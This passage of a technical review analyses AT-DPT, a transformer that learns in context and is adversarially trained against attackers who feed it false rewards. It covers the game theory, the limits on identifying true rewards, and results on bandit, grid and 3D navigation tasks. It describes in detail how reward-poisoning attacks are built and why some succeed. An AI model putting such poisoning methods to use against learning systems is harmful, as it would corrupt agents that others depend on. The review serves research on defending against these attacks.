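$$L(\mathcal M, \phi, \theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{h=1}^{H} \bar r_h\right] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \|\phi\|_2 - B\big)$$

where 𝓜 is the task and λ = 10. (A similar penalty, left out here, limits the variance of the false rewards.) The penalty is mild compared with what is at stake. If arm A pays 0.8 and arm B pays 0.5, an attacker who talks the agent into pulling B throughout costs it 150 over 500 pulls. Exceeding the budget by a whole unit costs the attacker only 10, so it pays to do so if the extra size makes the agent choose B even 34 more times.

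The attackers use REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, to maximise L. An attacker tries slightly different shifts and becomes more likely to repeat those that were followed by low true returns. It needs no access to the agent's weights, because it learns only from the outcomes.

Giving each task its own attacker matters because the most harmful shift depends on which arm is best. A single attacker for all tasks might learn to lower the first arm's rewards, and the agent could then learn to distrust low rewards from that arm. With 200 attackers, each tailored to its own task, the agent can't use an arm's number to tell which rewards are false and has to work it out from the rewards themselves.

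Sasnauskas and colleagues also train against adaptive attackers. Each attacker is a transformer of the same design as the agent and reads the history of actions and true rewards before choosing a false reward. AT-DPT adds each step to the agent's history immediately so that the agent can respond during an attack, whereas the original DPT added steps only at the end of the episode.

The whole second stage is cheap. In the bandit experiments, pretraining took about 3.4 hours on a GPU and adversarial training another 0.4.

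### A zero-sum game in disguise

The stated aim is a Nash equilibrium. Write U(𝓜, θ, φ) for the agent's average true return in task 𝓜 under attack φ. An equilibrium consists of agent weights θ* and one attack φ* for each task, such that

$$\theta^* \in \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal M}\, U(\mathcal M, \theta, \phi^*_{\mathcal M}), \qquad \phi^*_{\mathcal M} \in \arg\max_\phi\; L(\mathcal M, \phi, \theta^*)$$

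This is not obviously a minimax problem, since the two sides' payoffs don't add up to zero. The attacker pays a penalty, λP(φ), that nobody receives. But suppose that the agent did receive it. The penalty depends only on φ, so for any given attack the bonus is the same whatever the agent does, and the agent's best choice of θ stays the same. With the bonus, both sides are fighting over one quantity:

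$$W(\theta, \phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal M}\big[\,U(\mathcal M, \theta, \phi_{\mathcal M}) + \lambda P(\phi_{\mathcal M})\,\big]$$

The agent wants W to be high and the attackers want it to be low. Every Nash equilibrium of the original game is therefore a saddle point of W, and at a saddle point the order of play doesn't matter:

$$\max_\theta \min_\phi W = \min_\phi \max_\theta W = W(\theta^*, \phi^*)$$

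So if the training finds an equilibrium, the agent has a maximin policy. An attack within the budget has no penalty, so the agent's average true return under any such attack is at least W(θ*, φ*). This bound covers only the kinds of attack that the attackers could have chosen, at the same ε.

The argument is less secure for adaptive attackers. Their false rewards depend on the history, and the history depends on how the agent behaves. If the penalty is an average over the histories that occur, it depends on θ after all, and giving it to the agent as a bonus could change what the agent should do.

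### From the stated game to the training procedure

The agent in the game maximises its return, but the agent in the algorithm minimises a prediction loss, and these objectives can favour different choices. Suppose that a history leaves a 60 per cent chance that arm A is better by 0.05 and a 40 per cent chance that arm B is better by 0.5. The prediction loss is lowest if the network chooses A with probability 0.6, which loses an average of 0.132 per pull compared with the better arm. Always choosing B would lose only 0.03. Trying both arms can yield information that helps later, but the loss function includes neither that benefit nor how much worse the wrong arm is. Because the attackers still minimise the true return while the agent minimises log loss, the game that the algorithm plays is no longer zero-sum, even with the bonus.

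Sasnauskas and colleagues give a second description of their method, in which the agent minimises its prediction loss subject to every attacker responding as well as it can. This makes the agent a Stackelberg leader. In the algorithm, however, the agent updates on histories already recorded, so its gradient doesn't include the attackers' response to the update. The learning rates don't show which side leads either. The non-adaptive attackers use 0.03 and the agent uses 0.0001, but these rates are hard to compare because the attackers' rate applies to five numbers and the agent's applies to the weights of a transformer. The adaptive attackers, which are also transformers, use 0.00003, a lower rate than the agent's.

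It is also unclear whether an equilibrium exists. If every attacker lowered the rewards of its best arm, the agent could learn to treat a group of very low rewards as a sign of a good arm. The attackers would then do better to put such a group on a bad arm, after which the agent should drop the rule and the attackers could return to their first plan. Randomising can end such a cycle, as it did in the two-by-two game near the beginning, but here each attacker settles on one φ for its task instead of drawing from several. The population may do some of the mixing, since different attackers can settle on different tricks and the agent isn't told which one it faces. This makes an equilibrium more plausible but doesn't prove that one exists.

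A full theory would have to show that AT-DPT converges to an approximate equilibrium and that the approximation does little harm. Sasnauskas and colleagues leave both to future work, so the maximin guarantee applies only to the game they define, and whether a trained AT-DPT agent comes close to that guarantee is an empirical question.

### The corrected posterior

The training might also work because it may teach the network a form of posterior sampling. Lee and colleagues proved that DPT amounts to posterior sampling under two main conditions. The network must fit its training distribution perfectly, and the actions in its histories may depend only on what the agent could observe. (For tasks with changing states, the proof also needs a modified form of pretraining.) Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that AT-DPT also amounts to posterior sampling, but with a "corrected" posterior that allows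 for the attackers.

In a bandit, the correction concerns how likely each observed reward is. Let μ be a candidate list of true averages, and N(r; μ, σ²) the density of a normal distribution at r. Ordinary DPT treats an observed reward r̃ from arm a as a draw from N(r̃; μₐ, σ²). An agent that knows about the attackers would instead use

$$p(\mu \mid D^\dagger) \;\propto\; p(\mu) \prod_h \Big[(1-\varepsilon)\, N(\tilde r_h;\, \mu_{a_h}, \sigma^2) + \varepsilon\, N(\tilde r_h;\, \mu_{a_h} + \phi_{a_h}(\mu),\, \sigma^2)\Big]$$

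where φ(μ) is the shift that the attacker makes when the true averages are μ. Nobody programs this formula into AT-DPT. It is what the network would have to compute in order to predict the best arm as well as possible from poisoned histories.

The condition on the actions holds because the agent chooses them from D† alone. Lee and colleagues also show that a perfectly fitted network is the same whichever rule of this kind is used to collect the histories, so changes in the agent's behaviour from round to round do little harm. Changes in the attackers do matter, because they alter φ(μ).

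How well the correction works depends on what the false rewards look like. Suppose again that arm A is at 0.8 and arm B at 0.5, with noise of 0.3 and ε = 0.4, and that the attacker shifts A's rewards by either −3 or −0.9. The table shows what the agent would find after very many pulls.

| | Shift of −3 | Shift of −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed average of A | −0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trimmed mean of A, α = 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
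| Centre of A's true rewards | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Centre of A's false rewards | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Distance between the centres, in standard deviations | 10 | 3 |

Both shifts push the ordinary average of A below B's 0.5. The trimmed mean does badly too. After the larger shift, it removes all the false rewards from the bottom, but it also removes as many true rewards from the top, leaving only the lowest third of the true rewards.

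An agent with the corrected posterior can handle the shift of −3. Arm A's rewards fall into two separate clusters, and the lower one can't be the true rewards because, under the prior, no arm has a true average below 0. The agent can discard that cluster and average the rest, so it loses only about 40 per cent of its data on arm A.

The smaller lie is harder to deal with. The clusters overlap, and about 7 per cent of the rewards in each fall on the wrong side of the midpoint between them. More importantly, rewards around −0.1 are quite normal for a poor arm. The agent might be pulling a good arm whose rewards an attacker sometimes lowers, or a poor arm whose rewards it sometimes raises. The best clue is that true rewards should be in the majority, but this takes time to become reliable. The chance that at least half of A's rewards are false is about 32 per cent after 5 pulls, 24 per cent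 after 20 and 3 per cent after 100. An attacker may therefore do more damage to this agent with a lie of 0.9 than with one of 3, even if its budget allows both.

### When no amount of data helps

The argument for the corrected posterior requires the true averages to remain identifiable, meaning that different averages lead to different observed rewards in the long run. At ε = 0.5 this can fail even for simple shifts. An arm with a true average of 0.9 and a shift of −0.6 produces the same rewards as an arm with a true average of 0.3 and a shift of +0.6.

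At ε = 0.4 a constant shift gives itself away through the unequal sizes of the clusters, but an attacker who can choose any false rewards could remove this clue. Let d be the total variation distance between the true rewards of two arms, which is half the area between their two density curves. With suitable false rewards on each, the arms can look identical whenever

$$d \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

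For arms at 0.8 and 0.5, d is about 0.38, which is below the limit of 0.67 at ε = 0.4. Such an attacker could therefore make the two arms' rewards indistinguishable, however often the agent pulled them. It could hide any gap up to about 0.58 at ε = 0.4, but only up to about 0.08 at ε = 0.1. Identifiability is thus largely an assumption about the attacker, and the five-number attackers satisfy it more easily than a less constrained attacker would.

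Sasnauskas and colleagues argue that their guarantees also hold for attacks the agent hasn't met, as long as these stay within the budget. The posterior would be wrong for such an attack, because it is based on a different φ. The lower bound on the return would still hold if each training attacker had found the worst attack available to it, since no other attack could then do more damage. But REINFORCE may well have missed the worst attack, and an attacker outside the class used in training could do more damage.

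### Clean tasks and known answers

AT-DPT requires more from its training environment than most RL methods do. It must be given the best action in every training task, along with access to uncorrupted tasks or at least to recorded episodes on which it can simulate attacks. The best action is easy to supply in a bandit, because whoever generates the task knows each arm's average reward. But a defender who could always identify the best action in a real system might not need a learning agent.

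Lee and colleagues found that DPT performs only slightly worse when another RL agent provides the labels, but Sasnauskas and colleagues warn that an attacker already at work may make this impossible. They tested AT-DPT with some labels naming the second-best arm, and its performance fell as the share of such labels rose. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, relax the requirement for optimal labels further by training a transformer on records of suboptimal policies. Poor actions are a different problem from false rewards, and it is not yet known whether the two relaxations can be combined.

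The defence is therefore for agents that train in safe conditions and then work in unsafe ones. It offers little when the training rewards are themselves under attack, which is the situation that Li and colleagues studied in 2022. Sasnauskas and colleagues claim to be first in meta RL, but that claim is too broad given the 2022 paper, which they do not cite. Li and colleagues even suggest that their attack extends to recurrent agents such as RL², which adapt in context.

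### Evidence from in-context regression

Adversarial training had already made transformers more robust on a simpler in-context problem. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) gave a transformer 40 examples, each with an input x of 20 numbers and a label y = w · x. The weights w were hidden and differed from task to task, and the network had to predict the label of a new input. An attacker who knew the network could alter k of the examples to force a particular wrong prediction. Altering only the label is the closest parallel to a false reward.

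A single false label can provably control the prediction of a simple transformer with one layer and linear attention. The prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, so one false label, if large enough, can move it to any value, just as one extreme value can move an ordinary average. Attacks on larger GPT-2-type transformers generally required several false labels.

For adversarial training, Anwar and colleagues built a new attack on the current network for each training prompt, using five gradient steps. Several of their findings bear on AT-DPT:

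- Adding 100,000 adversarial steps after 500,000 ordinary ones worked about as well as 500,000 adversarial steps from scratch. This supports AT-DPT's choice of a short adversarial stage after normal pretraining.
- Networks that trained against three altered examples could also withstand seven, most clearly when the attacks altered the inputs. Training against false labels had a moderate cost in accuracy on clean prompts.
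- Longer prompts helped against a fixed number of altered examples, but not against a fixed proportion. Under ε-contamination the attacker controls a proportion, so a longer history may not protect an agent by itself.

They also found that attacks on one large transformer often failed to force the chosen prediction from a second transformer that differed only in its random seed. Sasnauskas and colleagues test each AT-DPT agent with attackers that trained against an agent from another seed, so that the agent does not face attacks it has already seen. If attacks on bandit agents transfer as poorly, these tests understate the worst case. The problem is probably smaller for five constant shifts than for attacks built separately for each prompt. Still, a new attacker trained against the finished, frozen agent would be a stricter test.

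Anwar and colleagues advise caution because linear regression is such a simple task. It also lacks a difficulty found in RL. The network's predictions don't affect which regression examples it sees, whereas a bandit agent that wrongly gives up on an arm stops collecting the rewards that could correct its mistake.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends the theory to classification of data in bell-shaped clusters. In RL, no published method seems to build directly on AT-DPT yet. The closest work is a workshop paper, *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation*, which pretrains a transformer on adversarial variations of its training environments to prepare it for disturbances in deployment. Its adversary varies the environments, so, like the methods that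 select hard tasks, this training may leave the agent just as vulnerable to false rewards.

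## Results on navigation tasks

A bandit agent misled by a false reward can correct its mistake on the next pull, but an agent in a navigation task may move away from its goal and then have to walk back. Sasnauskas and colleagues tested AT-DPT on two navigation tasks, a small grid called Darkroom2 and a simulated 3D room called Miniworld.

### The grid and its attacker

Darkroom2 is a 5 × 5 grid with two hidden goals. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step on one goal, 2 for each step on the other, and 0 elsewhere. It sees only its own position. An episode has 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. There are up to 600 ways to place the two goals, so the agent has to search for the one with the larger reward and then stay there.

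An agent that already knew where the larger goal was would reach it in at most 8 steps and earn at least about 380. An agent that settles on the smaller goal can't earn more than 200. DPT earns 306.8 in the clean environment, as much as an agent would earn if it found the larger goal after about 47 steps and collected nothing before that.

The attacker learns a change of −1, 0 or 1 for each of the 125 combinations of position and action, so the agent observes rewards from −1 to 3. The attacker is limited mainly by ε and the cap of 1 on each change. The budget B of 10 hardly limits it, because changing all 125 rewards by 1 gives a vector of length √125 ≈ 11.2 and a penalty of only 12 points.

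That cap protects a patient learner. Suppose the attacker subtracts 1 at the larger goal and adds 1 at the smaller one. At ε = 0.4, the agent observes averages of

$$2 - 0.4 = 1.6 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 + 0.4 = 1.4$$

Under this attack both goals give a mixture of 1s and 2s, and the agent has to work out which number is more common at each. The larger goal still has the higher average reward, as it would for any ε below 0.5, so a learner that visits both goals often enough will find the right one. The bandit attackers were not limited in this way and could reverse the order of two arms. The attack on navigation works on agents that settle on a goal too quickly, such as DPT. The rewards in DPT's pretraining tasks had no noise, so a single reward of 2 was enough to identify the larger goal.

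Sasnauskas and colleagues illustrate one learned attack, from the middle of an AT-DPT training run. The attacker concentrated on cells near the goal, and on the larger goal itself it added 1, so that the agent observed a reward of 3. This made the best cell look even better and also identified it, since no other cell could show a 3. But the network had not seen a 3 during pretraining, and it responded by staying in a cell with a low reward. The attack worked because the reward was unfamiliar, and after the next round of training the network ignored the same attack. This single example doesn't show how many of the learned attacks were of this kind.

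### Scores in Darkroom2

The table gives the average true reward per episode at ε = 0.4, where higher is better. "Worst attacker" is the lowest score against the four trained attackers, one for each method. The ± figures are 95 per cent confidence intervals from 10 replications. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the long-term value of every action in every state.

| Method | Own attacker | Worst attacker | Random attack | Clean environment |
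|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 242.2 ± 11.9 | 239.1 | 258.2 | 267.4 ± 15.1 |
| Natural policy gradient (NPG) | 228.9 ± 4.0 | 228.1 | 235.3 | 241.7 ± 7.5 |
| Q-learning | 224.7 ± 7.3 | 198.1 | 229.0 | 225.6 ± 5.4 |
| DPT | 143.5 ± 11.0 | 143.5 | 266.2 | 306.8 ± 7.1 |

Adversarial training helps the transformer. The attackers trained against DPT cut its reward by more than half, to less than it could earn by settling on the smaller goal. Against those attackers, AT-DPT scores 267.5, no worse than in the clean environment. Attackers trained against AT-DPT reduce its score by about 25 points, or 9 per cent.

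When there is no attack, AT-DPT scores 39.4 lower than DPT, a loss of 13 per cent. If the runs are independent, the intervals imply a loss of between 7 and 18 per cent. AT-DPT also has no advantage over DPT against random false rewards, where DPT scores 266.2.

AT-DPT's lead over NPG is much less certain. The lead is 13 points, with an uncertainty of about 13, when each method faces its own attacker, and 11 points, with an uncertainty of 12, when each faces its worst attacker. AT-DPT may be slightly better, or the two may be equal.

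At lower rates of corruption, Q-learning catches up:

| Score against own attacker | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 269.9 | 261.0 | 242.2 |
| NPG | 247.7 | 239.5 | 228.9 |
| Q-learning | 264.1 | 246.2 | 224.7 |
| DPT | 199.0 | 171.9 | 143.5 |

At ε = 0.1 the gap between AT-DPT and Q-learning is 6 points, and each score has an interval of at least ±16, so there is no evidence of a difference. Q-learning's score under corruption falls as ε rises, but its score in the clean environment falls almost identically, from 266.0 in the ε = 0.1 tests to 225.6 in the ε = 0.4 tests. A clean environment has no false rewards at any ε, so something else about the Q-learning runs must have changed. AT-DPT's clean score can vary with ε because its training does, but there is no obvious reason for Q-learning's to vary.

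### Why the comparison is uneven

NPG and Q-learning practise for 100 episodes (20,000 steps) in each task before scoring begins. AT-DPT starts with an empty history and has a single episode of 200 steps, so its score includes the time it spends searching. Sasnauskas and colleagues see this speed as the main advantage of their method, and it makes a tie with NPG more impressive. But AT-DPT has already trained on many other grids, with the best actions supplied and against attackers of the same type, while NPG and Q-learning start each task untrained.

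The attackers also received unequal training, with 300 rounds for those aimed at the transformers (the paper also gives the figure as 400) and only 5 for those aimed at NPG and Q-learning. The attackers trained against Q-learning lower its score by less than one point, while those trained against AT-DPT lower Q-learning's score by 27 points. Five rounds were evidently too few to find Q-learning's weaknesses, and the same may be true for NPG.

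The single-task learners also do worse than they should without any attack. After 100 episodes, a good learner should know where the larger goal is and earn at least 380. NPG's clean score of 241.7 would fit an agent that settles on the larger goal in about a quarter of the tasks and on the smaller one in the rest. An agent that is already on the smaller goal has less to lose, so NPG's apparent robustness may partly reflect how little it has learned. A Q-learning agent that explored more thoroughly might beat AT-DPT by a wide margin after the same practice, even under attack, because these attackers can't reverse the average rewards of the two goals. The tests therefore support AT-DPT for agents that must adapt within one episode, but they provide little evidence about which method is best for an agent that can practise for 100.

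Sasnauskas and colleagues support NPG's robustness with a theorem from *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, which limits NPG's loss to the order of the square root of the fraction of corrupted episodes. But in Darkroom2 the attacker can falsify 40 per cent of the steps in every episode, so the fraction of corrupted episodes is essentially 1 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The cap on each of the attacker's changes seems a better explanation for why averaging over many episodes works.

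### Miniworld and its wide intervals

In Miniworld, the agent stands in a room with a box of a different colour in each corner. One box is the target, but the agent doesn't know which. It sees the room as images of 25 × 25 pixels. Each episode has 250 steps, and the attacker's budget is B = 5. The single-task learner here is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that keeps each update small. It again trains for 100 episodes on each task. The table gives the average rewards at ε = 0.4.

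| Method | AT-DPT's attackers | DPT's attackers | Random attack | Clean environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 104.8 ± 16.0 | 116.8 ± 18.8 | 108.6 ± 15.1 | 112.7 ± 23.9 |
| DPT | 81.2 ± 12.2 | 70.2 ± 15.0 | 102.7 ± 13.1 | 110.0 ± 14.7 |
| PPO | 83.5 ± 7.4 | 83.8 ± 7.2 | 92.9 ± 7.3 | 123.5 ± 8.1 |

The results are similar to those on Darkroom2. AT-DPT keeps 93 per cent of its clean score against its own attackers, while DPT keeps 64 per cent against its own. PPO does best in the clean environment but loses about a third of its reward under attack.

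With only 10 runs per method, the intervals are wide. When AT-DPT and DPT each face their own attackers, AT-DPT leads by 35 ± 22 points. Against AT-DPT's attackers, it leads PPO by 21 ± 18 points. Both leads are probably real, but either could be much smaller than measured. In the clean environment, AT-DPT scores 2.7 ± 28 points above DPT. This estimate is too imprecise to show that adversarial training leaves clean performance intact in Miniworld, because a 13 per cent loss, as in Darkroom2, would be only 14 points.

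AT-DPT's advantage over PPO also depends on heavy corruption. Against AT-DPT's attackers at ε = 0.1, PPO scores 117.9 and AT-DPT scores 111.1. At ε = 0.2, PPO scores 105.1 and AT-DPT scores 115.5. Neither difference is larger than its uncertainty.

No attacker trained against PPO, so PPO's scores under attack may be too favourable. At ε = 0.1, random false rewards lowered PPO's score to 101.5, a larger drop than AT-DPT's attackers caused. Attackers trained to fool a transformer apparently don't exploit PPO's weaknesses well. An attacker trained against PPO might lower its score further and widen AT-DPT's lead.

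### Does the method scale?

Sasnauskas and colleagues claim that their method scales to larger environments. The Miniworld experiment supports this for larger observations. Each Miniworld image contains 1,875 numbers (25 × 25 pixels in three colours), whereas the agent in Darkroom2 sees only its position. The extra computation was manageable. Pretraining took about 13.1 hours per run on a GPU, compared with 1.4 for Darkroom2, and adversarial training took 2.7 hours, compared with 0.6.

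False rewards make the task harder to infer, but they don't make images harder to interpret. In Miniworld the agent only has to identify one box out of four, while Darkroom2 has up to 600 possible arrangements of the goals. Miniworld therefore tests whether AT-DPT still works when the agent also has to learn to interpret images. A stronger test of scale would have many more possible tasks, or rewards that arrive only after a long series of correct actions, so that the agent would have few true rewards to check the false ones against. It should also include adaptive attackers, which are missing from the results for both navigation tasks.

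Larger environments would also make it harder to supply the best actions for training. In Darkroom2, Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced some of the optimal demonstrations with suboptimal ones. The table shows the effect at ε = 0.4.

| Suboptimal demonstrations | Own attacker | Clean environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 242.2 | 267.4 |
| 10 per cent | 225.2 | 250.2 |
| 20 per cent | 199.4 | 219.1 |
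| 30 per cent | 178.6 | 190.5 |

AT-DPT's score under attack stays at 90 per cent or more of its clean score in every row, so poor demonstrations make the agent worse at the task without making it easier to deceive. Even when 30 per cent of the demonstrations are poor, AT-DPT scores higher under attack than the 143.5 of a DPT agent with perfect demonstrations. But at 20 per cent it already scores well below NPG's 228.9, and NPG needs no demonstrations. In an environment where nobody can calculate the best action, the quality of the demonstrations may limit AT-DPT more than the size of the images does.
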